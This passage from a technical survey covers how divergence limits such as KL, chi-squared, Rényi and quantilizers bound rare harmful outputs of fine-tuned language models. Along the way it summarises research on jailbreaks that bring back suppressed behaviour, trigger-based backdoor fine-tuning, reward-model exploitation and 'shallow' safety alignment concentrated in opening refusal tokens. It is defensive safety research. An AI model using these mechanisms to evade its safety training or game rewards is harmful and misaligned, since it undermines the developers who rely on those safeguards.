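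The experiment is also relevant to amplification, since the proposal is a model fine-tuned under a KL penalty. Yang and colleagues note that the proposal has to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event by a factor of more than a million for the event to appear reliably in 512 samples. Their training took 300 steps and 38,400 samples, and the original model would be very unlikely to produce such an event even once in that many samples. RL with an all-or-nothing reward cannot reinforce a behavior that it never samples, but a signal that gives partial credit removes this obstacle.

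Another approach uses extrapolation instead of reweighting. It requires a less safe variant of the model, such as a copy that no longer refuses. At each token, it mixes the two models' logits (the raw scores that become probabilities), with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the variant. In tests with Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as α increased, wherever compliance was below 50%. Extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's compliance rate.

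The tests used requests that got no compliance in 100 attempts. The extrapolated estimates matched plain sampling with up to 30 times as many attempts at distinguishing requests that would get some compliance in 100,000 attempts from those that would get none. This is evidence that the method ranks requests correctly, but it does not show that its probabilities are accurate. The straight line is an observed pattern that is not guaranteed to hold. The extrapolation will miss the original model's rare failures if they take a form that the variant does not favor.

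### Forecasting the worst prompt

Most requests in a deployment never appear in a test set, so developers also need to know how the probability varies across prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of harm among all the queries a deployed model will receive. They estimate the probability p of a harmful output for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to a fraction of 1/n gives the forecast for n queries.

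The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of all harmful answers. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

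A smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but it covered much larger probabilities because it used at most 500 samples per query.

The forecast works only if the test queries resemble the worst ones in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum show that such underestimates arise when a rare type of prompt is missing from the test set, or when the highest scores rise faster than the line. With the ten scores that Jones and colleagues used, sampling noise usually makes the forecast too high.

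More controlled work treats the prompt as the only source of randomness. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave small transformers random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. They ran more than four billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

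Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that trigger the token, gave the best estimates. Methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolated into its tail were less accurate, but still better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it does not require finding an input that triggers the failure.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later found a less clear-cut ranking of the methods. They point out that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates because their error measure is undefined at zero. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

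Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. It moves a population of activations through rising thresholds toward the point where the target token is the model's top choice, then multiplies the fractions that pass each threshold. Twenty steps with a pass rate of one half each correspond to a probability of about one in a million. This method had the lowest error for two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for more, an older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable in a safety audit.

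### Why suppressed behaviors remain possible

Very rare behaviors probably persist because training on a model's own samples penalizes a behavior only when it appears, so the behavior is penalized less often as it gets rarer. The divergence budget doesn't stop training from eliminating them, because any practical budget is large enough to allow it.

Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a prompt can bring back any behavior that training has suppressed but not removed. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If each sentence of the prompt is more probable under the bad component, by d nats on average, then after n sentences

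odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × exp(n × d)

The bad component, with weight α, reaches even odds after about ln(1/α)/d sentences, where d is measured in nats per sentence. At one nat per sentence, that is 14 sentences for a weight of one in a million and 21 for one in a billion. The number of sentences grows only logarithmically with the component's rarity, and rarity also has a logarithmic effect in the bound on fine-tuning.

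Any model can be split into its harmful and harmless outputs, so treating it as a mixture is a mild assumption. Assuming that the two components keep assigning different probabilities to the prompt, sentence after sentence, is much stronger. Safety training can make suspicious prompts followed by refusals more likely under the model. Such prompts are then likely under the well-behaved component too, so d may be close to zero. If d is 0.01 nats per sentence, reaching even odds would take about 1,400 sentences, which may not fit in the model's context window. The theorem establishes that a suitable prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find. It also does not cover behaviors with a probability of exactly zero, which can occur when the sampling software discards improbable tokens.

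Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Mission Impossible*. They separate what a prompt asks about from how it is phrased, and show that a pretrained model will imitate harmful responses in its training data. They also derive a lower bound on the chance that an attacker who controls the phrasing can jailbreak the aligned model. The bound assumes that rephrasing can shift the model's distribution of responses by some minimum amount. How much the bound implies for a particular model depends on whether safety training moved that distribution further from harmful answers than rephrasing can move it back.

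Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing raised some probabilities more than a millionfold, which gives these arguments some practical support. But the paraphrases were about as short as the original requests, so they do not confirm Wolf and colleagues' mechanism.

### What the measured values allow after fine-tuning

A low starting probability guarantees little about the probability after fine-tuning, as two of Angell and colleagues' estimates show. Qwen2.5-7B had a q of 0.0002 on the request about xenophobic attitudes, and Phi-4 had a q of 5 × 10⁻¹² on the request about making someone feel inferior. With a budget of 0.1 nats on the prompt, the final probability can be at most 2.6% for Qwen and 0.51% for Phi-4. With one nat, the limits are 17% and 4.6%. Qwen's starting probability is 40 million times Phi-4's, but its limit is only about five times as high at the smaller budget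 and four times as high at the larger.

Even a thousandfold error in the smaller estimate would matter little. If Phi-4's true q were 5 × 10⁻⁹, its limit at 0.1 nats would be about 0.76%.

Forecasts across prompts may not hold after fine-tuning either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions of risk scores with a tiny KL divergence can differ by an arbitrarily large amount in their extreme values. Their result is about differences between test and deployment prompts, but the mathematics applies equally to one model's scores before and after fine-tuning.

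For example, suppose one prompt in a trillion has a more than 50% chance of producing harm, and fine-tuning raises that share to one in a million. If nothing else changes, the two distributions of scores are only 0.000013 nats apart. A test on 1,000 prompts would include none of these prompts 99.9% of the time, and its ten highest scores would then lead to the same forecast as before. A deployment with ten million prompts would contain about ten dangerous prompts.

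Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments found large changes of this kind in both directions. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, never to reveal a password, then fine-tuned it to make forecasts of its worst leaks more accurate. A version designed to change the model as little as possible had a measured divergence of 0.00046 nats from the original, but its highest leak probability on new passwords fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average. A similar training run without safeguards against raising the risk cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but increased the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

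## Which divergence measures hold rare events down

A KL divergence budget of 0.1 lets a one-in-a-million behavior rise to 1.2% of outputs. The same budget on total variation lets it rise to 10%. A budget of 0.1 on the logarithm of the largest probability ratio lets it rise only to 1.1 in a million.

### One behavior under five limits

Four of the five measures compared here are f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average, over the reference model's outputs, of a convex function f of the probability ratio. The merging step in the KL proof works for all of them. In the general form that Ortega gives, a divergence of at most B implies

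q f(p/q) + (1 − q) f((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ B

Total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, so p can be at most q + B, or 0.100001.

KL(reference || fine-tuned) uses f(t) = −ln t. The behavior's own term, q ln(q/p), is negligible here at about −0.00001, leaving −ln(1 − p) ≤ 0.1. So p can be at most 1 − exp(−0.1), or 0.095. This limit doesn't depend on the starting probability, so even a behavior the reference model never produces could reach 9.5%.

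KL(fine-tuned || reference) uses f(t) = t ln t and gives the limit of 0.012 derived earlier.

The chi-squared divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)². The inequality becomes (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ B, so p can be at most about q + √(Bq), or 0.00032. Some papers define the divergence as half this amount, which raises the limit to 0.00045.

If the log of the largest probability ratio is capped at B, no output can become more than exp(B) times as probable as it was under the pretrained model. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful outputs gives p ≤ q exp(B), or 0.0000011.

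| Measure | Largest p, budget 0.1, q = 1 in a million | Largest p, budget 0.1, q = 1 in a billion | Largest p, q = 1 in a million, budget matched to a useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL averaged over the reference model's outputs | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| KL averaged over the fine-tuned model's outputs | 0.012 | 0.0068 | 0.0029 |
| Chi-squared | 0.00032 | 0.000010 | 0.00020 |
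| Log of the largest ratio | 0.0000011 | 0.0000000011 | 0.0000012 |

The same numerical budget allows different amounts of useful change under different measures, so the first two columns alone are an unfair comparison. The last column therefore sets each budget to exactly what a developer would need to raise the share of polite answers from 50% to 60%. That is 0.1 for total variation, 0.020 nats for KL in either direction, 0.04 for chi-squared and 0.18 for the log ratio. Matching the budgets this way narrows some gaps between the measures but leaves their order unchanged.

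The tighter measures need much larger budgets if the useful behavior is also uncommon. Raising a skill from 1% to 50% takes 1.6 nats of KL(fine-tuned || reference), which would let the one-in-a-million behavior reach 15%. The same increase takes a chi-squared divergence of 24, which would allow 0.5%, or a ratio cap of 50, which would allow 0.005%.

### How each measure charges for rarity

The differences come from the behavior's own term, q f(p/q). When q is tiny, this term is roughly p times the slope of f at very large ratios. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) lists this slope as zero for −ln t, ½ for total variation, and infinity for t ln t and chi-squared. If the slope is finite, moving 1% of the probability to a behavior adds about the same divergence whether the behavior started at one in a million or one in a trillion. If the slope is infinite, the added divergence keeps growing as the behavior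 gets rarer, with the logarithm of the ratio under KL(fine-tuned || reference) and with the ratio itself under chi-squared.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use this property of total variation to argue that it is a worse safety limit than KL. They prove that if an agent maximizes reward under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability. Adding a given amount of probability uses the same amount of the budget for any action, so the agent does best by using the whole budget on those actions. If the reward is flawed and those actions are harmful, the agent makes them more likely, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

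Cohen and colleagues prefer KL because any outcome that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible as long as the KL divergence is finite. This advantage matters less for language models, because the standard output layer gives every token a positive probability. In the table's example, switching from total variation to KL lowers the limit by a factor of about eight.

The direction of the KL divergence matters almost as much, but experiments on reasoning favor the opposite direction, KL(reference || fine-tuned). *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared penalties in RL with verifiable rewards on a Llama model, using Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. KL(fine-tuned || reference) kept Pass@k high on the trained task, but on other tasks Pass@k fell further than it did in training without a penalty. KL(reference || fine-tuned) and the Jensen–Shannon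 divergence, which compares both models with their average, generalized well across tasks.

Those two measures preserve variety because they heavily penalize dropping outputs that the reference model often produces, but only lightly penalize adding new ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a finite slope of ln 2 in the form that *f-GRPO and Beyond* uses, so a budget of 0.1 would let the one-in-a-million behavior reach about 14%. A developer who picks one of these measures to preserve reasoning diversity gives up most of the protection against rare events.

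### The same measures as penalties

The measures differ even more when the limit is a penalty instead of a cap. Suppose, as before, that the behavior earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and q is one in a million. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the best policy under each penalty. The chi-squared penalty multiplies reference probabilities by a linear function of reward, 1 + (reward − λ)/(2β), where λ makes the new probabilities sum to one. The multiplier under KL(fine-tuned || reference) is exponential. At β = 0.1, the behavior's probability rises to six in a million under chi-squared, 2.2% under KL(fine-tuned || reference), 90% under KL(reference || fine-tuned), and 100% under total variation.

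Any of these penalties fails if β is too small. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot stop nearly all the probability from concentrating on one strategy (a group of solutions that training reinforces or suppresses together) once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. In their mathematics training runs, accuracy eventually collapsed with either penalty, as it did without one.

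Under KL(fine-tuned || reference), a single rare behavior becomes nearly certain once β falls below the earlier threshold of 0.072, or about 1/ln(1/q). Under chi-squared, certainty becomes optimal only once β falls to q/2, or 0.0000005. Making the behavior a thousand times rarer lowers the KL threshold by a third and the chi-squared threshold by a factor of a thousand.

### Training language models with chi-squared

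Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used this property to build a training method called χPO. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO scores each response by β times its log probability ratio. χPO adds the ratio itself to the logarithm, a one-line change equivalent to penalizing the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The method includes the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula linking rewards to ratios.

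With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under this mixed penalty multiplies any output's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. Under KL alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the two expressions equal 21 and about 485 million.

Their illustration has four possible responses. A safe one has probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare ones each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of training pairs, and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. The fourth also has reward 0. There is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrongly which one has reward 1. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, their formulas show the probability of the rare response with reward 0 rising from 0.05% to 50% under KL and to 0.4% under the mixed penalty.

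Chi-squared also has a statistical justification. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's outputs, its average error on the fine-tuned model's outputs is at most ε√(1 + χ²). KL gives no such guarantee, because even when the KL divergence is small, the average error can be large if the reward model is very wrong on rare outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same sum of KL and chi-squared and also learns from numerical ratings.

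Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a related guarantee for a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. Suppose the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8 on the reference model's outputs, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.1. If the proxy has risen by more than √((1 − 0.8²) × 0.1), or about 0.19 standard deviations, the true reward cannot fall below its starting level.

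Laidlaw and colleagues also ran RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. At the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, so this is weak evidence for chi-squared. Chi-squared had a more practical advantage in that it worked over a wider range of coefficients. The experiment measured average reward, which a change in the rate of a one-in-a-million harm would barely affect.

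### The Rényi family

Rényi divergences connect KL to the ratio cap. For an order α above 1,

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln(average of ratio^(α − 1) over the fine-tuned model's outputs)

Rényi divergence gives more weight to large probability ratios between the fine-tuned and reference models as its order, α, increases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three special cases. The divergence approaches KL(fine-tuned || reference) as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the log of the largest ratio as α grows without limit. For any two models, the divergence never falls as α rises, so a cap at one order also applies at every lower order.

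Merging the outputs into harmful and harmless groups gives

p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ exp((α − 1)B)

Both terms on the left are positive. Dropping the second and solving for p leaves a simple bound:

p ≤ (q exp(B))^((α−1)/α)

| Order α | Simple bound, q = 1 in a million, B = 0.1 | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 1 (KL) | 1 | 0.012 |
| 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00033 |
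| 4 | 0.000034 | 0.000024 |
| 10 | 0.0000044 | 0.0000041 |
| Infinite (ratio cap) | 0.0000011 | 0.0000011 |

The simple bound is useless near order 1, where the dropped term matters most, and nearly exact at high orders. Its exponent also determines how much the bound on p falls as the event becomes rarer under q. If q falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 32 at order 2 and about 500 at order 10, but by a factor of less than two under KL.

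### Rényi-regularized training

Zhang and colleagues studied reward models that occasionally give extreme scores. Suppose the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score above t is exp(−√t), a heavier tail than a bell curve's. A KL budget of 0.1 allows outputs scoring above 10,000 to reach a probability of about 0.001, which adds about 10 to the average reward. Outputs scoring above a million can reach about 0.0001, which adds about 100. The average reward therefore has no upper limit at any positive KL budget. With an order-2 Rényi budget of 0.1, outputs scoring just above 10,000 add less than 10⁻¹⁸ to the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average reward stays finite at any fixed Rényi budget for a broad class of such tails.

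Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. Common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the power of 6, 8 or 10. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and leveled off. A second experiment, in which a model learned to exploit a real reward model's flaws, showed the same contrast between KL and Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

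All these runs used β = 1. Since the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, the same β can impose a stronger penalty at a higher order. Some of the improvement may come from this stronger penalty. A comparison at matched training reward or matched KL would separate its effect from that of the order itself. The theory supports a difference in how the penalties treat extreme outputs, but the experiments did not measure the rate of any rare harmful behavior.

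### Quantilizers

A quantilizer has a built-in ratio cap. It ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by score and samples at random from a top fraction of them. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal of quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring action. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the top 1% by probability, which makes each remaining output 100 times as likely, so no event can become more than 100 times as probable.

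Suppose harmful outputs have a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, and a quantilizer samples from the top 1% of that distribution, ranked by a score. Even if the score is flawed and ranks every harmful output in the top 1%, the quantilizer produces one only once in 10,000 outputs on average. If they all rank lower, it never produces one. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL budget of that size, with no other constraint, would allow the probability of harmful outputs to reach 38%.

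The quantilizer's expected harm is also at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, whatever non-negative harm is assigned to each output. Taylor also showed that no other policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Any such policy can give an output at most 100 times its probability under the trusted distribution, and raising the highest-scoring outputs to that limit first maximizes the expected score.

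Quantilizers are also the limit of Rényi-regularized training as the order α grows. Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under a binding Rényi cap removes outputs below a reward threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by a factor proportional to (reward − threshold)^(1/(α−1)). At order 2, this factor rises linearly with reward. As the order grows, the exponent approaches zero and all the remaining outputs get the same factor. Capping the log probability ratio at 0.1 corresponds to keeping the top 90.5% of outputs, which allows very little optimization.

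Tests of quantilizers have given mixed results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations in two control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than RL agents trained on the flawed score in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the theoretical guarantee, though the guarantee does not strictly apply to the trained networks because they only approximate a quantilizer.

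### What tighter limits cost

A ratio cap limits useful rare behaviors as much as harmful ones. If a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, a cap of 100 keeps its success rate at or below 1%. A KL budget of 4.6 nats, the largest KL divergence possible under that cap, could raise it to about 57%. RL for reasoning often aims for this kind of amplification.

Caps also compound when a developer applies them separately to each token or action. A log-ratio cap of 0.1 per token lets a 100-token output become about 22,000 (exp(10)) times as probable. MIRI's announcement lists repeated decisions as a setting where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. A cap on the whole output avoids this, but enforcing it by sampling from the top fraction requires many candidates per answer, roughly 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

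Tight limits are hard to check because the largest ratio may belong to an output that no sample contains. Even chi-squared is hard to estimate. Suppose fine-tuning raises a behavior's probability from one in a million to 320 in a million, and this increase accounts for the entire chi-squared divergence of 0.1. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain no instance of the behavior 73% of the time, and the estimated divergence will then be about zero. If exactly one instance appears, the estimate will be about 0.32, three times too high. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to limit how much training changes the distribution of situations the agent reaches. That divergence has no closed form, so they trained a separate network to estimate it.

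All these limits are relative to the reference model, so they protect only as far as that model is safe. For the request whose worst paraphrase drew a harmful answer 28% of the time, a ratio cap of four allows that paraphrase to draw one every time, because four times 28% is more than 100%.

Keeping a fine-tuned policy close to an imitator of a trusted policy does not guarantee that it stays close to the trusted policy itself. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the trusted policy never takes a certain action, but its imitator takes it with a small probability. Imitation training keeps KL(trusted || imitator) small, but if the fine-tuned policy matches the imitator exactly, KL(fine-tuned || trusted) is infinite. They propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted policy assigns to it, and asks a human for help with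 the remaining probability. If the true policy is among those models, a KL limit relative to this reference is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted policy. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such a reference for a large language model.

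## How the budget adds up over tokens and prompts

A budget of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token answer, which is enough to raise a behavior from one in a million outputs to about 76% of them. Training code often reports divergence per token, averaged over many prompts, while the bound applies to whole outputs on a given prompt. A developer therefore has to convert the reported number before using it to limit a rare behavior.

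### From tokens to whole outputs

The conversion uses the chain rule for KL divergence. For an output of T tokens,

KL(whole output) = Σ (t = 1 to T) average of KL(next token at position t, given the tokens before it)

The divergence at each position is averaged over beginnings that the fine-tuned model writes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that these averages add up to the divergence over the whole output. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio of two models' probabilities for it is a sum of log ratios, one per token. Averaging each term over the fine-tuned model's outputs gives the divergence at that position.

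At 0.02 nats per token, a 5-token answer has a budget of 0.1 nats, which limits the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to 1.2%. The limit is 9.5% at 50 tokens and 76% at 500, and beyond about 690 tokens the budget can make the behavior certain. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens reaches 10 nats at 0.001 nats per token. *VeriCache* (2026) points out that total divergence grows at least linearly with length if the average divergence at every position stays above some fixed amount.

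A limit on the average over 500 positions allows a model to use all 10 nats at one position and none at the others. A cap of 0.02 nats at every position would be much stricter for a behavior that depends on a single token, limiting its probability to about 0.29%.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) emphasizes that the chain rule requires text from the fine-tuned model. Suppose a harmful answer takes two unlikely steps. The reference model uses a certain opening in one of every thousand answers, and it continues harmfully after one in a thousand of those openings. Fine-tuning raises the first probability to 50% and the second to nearly 100%, so the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to about one half. On the fine-tuned model's own answers, the first step adds 2.76 nats to the divergence. The second adds 6.91 nats in the half of answers that use the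 opening, or 3.45 on average, for a total of 6.21.

The per-token sum is only 2.77 nats on answers from the reference model, where the second step almost never comes up, but 9.67 nats on a fixed set of harmful answers, where it always does. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own training penalty, a per-token average on fixed text, which it describes as a practical substitute that does not equal the whole-output divergence.

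### From one prompt to many

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that researchers usually report the average divergence over a set of prompts. An average of 0.01 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand if the model's behavior on the other 999 is unchanged. With 10 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior can rise to 76% on that prompt. If a group of prompts makes up a fraction w of the mix, an average budget of B allows an average of up to B/w within the group.

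Spreading the budget evenly allows more harmful outputs in total than concentrating it this way. If every prompt used 0.01 nats, the behavior could appear in 0.16% of all outputs, compared with about 0.08% when one prompt in a thousand uses the whole budget. But that rare group may include all requests for, say, weapon instructions, and the people who send them would then get a harmful answer three times in four.

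Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured such a change by fine-tuning two safety-trained models on 200 examples to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 7.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. With the trigger, it rose from 1.7% to 90.9% for Llama and from 1.8% to 82.3% for Gemma. If these rates match the models' own probabilities, the fine-tuned Llama model diverged from the original by at least 3.4 nats on average on requests with the trigger. If such requests made up one in 10,000 of all prompts, they would add only 0.00034 nats to the average over all prompts.

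On prompts where training never computes the penalty, w is zero and there is no bound. For example, RL on mathematics problems measures and penalizes divergence only on mathematics answers. The same parameters produce the model's answers to harmful requests, and those answers can change without affecting the logged divergence.

Divergence can differ greatly between kinds of prompt. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for safety training of reasoning models, produced high divergence from the base model throughout responses in a safety dataset, but very low divergence on general data. Someone measuring only the general data would have thought that training had changed little.

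### Why a few tokens can decide the outcome

The uniformly rescaled model reaches a given probability of harm with the least divergence. Let h be the reference model's probability that an answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far. The rescaled model makes a token more probable if it raises h and less probable if it lowers h. Tokens that leave h unchanged keep their probabilities and add nothing to the divergence.

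If the first token determines whether the model complies, all of the divergence occurs at that token. Raising the probability of compliance from one in a million to one half then takes 6.2 nats at the first token, which averages to 0.012 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

Real models come fairly close to this case. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and it answered 68.6% of them harmfully. When they made its answers begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" to 2.1%. The corresponding rates for the base version of Gemma-7B were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. The safety-trained Llama model began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of these instructions, and the safety-trained Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

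After the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully 42% of the time, and after forty tokens it did so 57% of the time. Its harmful answers are therefore rare largely because it rarely begins one. In an extreme case, a behavior has a starting probability of one in a million because its first token has that probability and every later token is certain.

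### Qi and colleagues' per-token measurements

To find out where in an answer safety training changes a model's behavior, Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions, then computed KL(safety-trained || base) at every token of those answers. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training uses most of its KL budget on those first tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment.

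These per-token values do not add up to the divergence of a whole output, because neither model generated the answers. A model that nearly always refuses will almost never reach the tenth token of a harmful answer, so the chain rule gives that position almost no weight. The per-token values still measure how much safety training changes the model's behavior once a harmful answer has begun.

A second measurement does satisfy the chain rule's condition. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and computed KL(fine-tuned || safety-trained) on the fine-tuned model's own answers.

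| Training steps | Harmful answers | Smallest average divergence that allows this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.42 nats |
| 4 | 76.4% | 2.7 nats |
| 6 | 87.9% | 3.3 nats |

The last column applies the two-outcome divergence to the measured rates. Over a 300-token answer, 3.3 nats would average 0.011 nats per token. But the divergence that Qi and colleagues measured was very uneven, and was again largest at the first few tokens. The safety-trained model had assigned very low probabilities to the openings of the harmful examples, so the training loss and its gradient were largest there. They therefore tried a training objective that limits changes at the first five tokens.

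### Why safety training favors the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens. First, people who write example refusals have no reason to write one that starts with harmful content and then changes course. Second, RLHF rewards or penalizes the model's own responses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

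Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a gradient-based explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model tends to continue it. Training has little effect on a token that is already nearly certain, so most of the learning happens at the first few tokens. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared size of the softmax gradient (how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the logits) is less than 2ε.

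Lyu and colleagues also measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off around 0.5 instead of near 1. At 0.5 the theorem's bound is 1, which is too loose to imply anything. As they say, the measurements fit the general idea, but the theorem's assumption doesn't hold.

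*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient from many loss terms, while the last tokens affect only their own loss terms.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Other work also finds that some tokens matter far more than others. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its safety-trained version on harmful questions. It identified the 50 tokens whose probabilities differed most as the ones that carry the safety training. In *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a model to match a safer teacher, tokens related to safety made up 29.0% of the candidate tokens and 48.3% of the divergence, or about 2.3 times as much divergence per token as the rest. Still, slightly more than half of the divergence came from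 function words and other tokens with little bearing on safety.

How strongly divergence is concentrated in the opening tokens depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowers the log probability of unsafe tokens. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. Qi and colleagues got a similar result by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. After forty tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. *SAVeR²* is another exception to this concentration, because its divergence on safety data is sustained.

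The decisive tokens can also come later in the text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and state a decision before it responds. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models whose safety training was only partly effective, the internal signal for refusing stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply in the last tokens before the answer.

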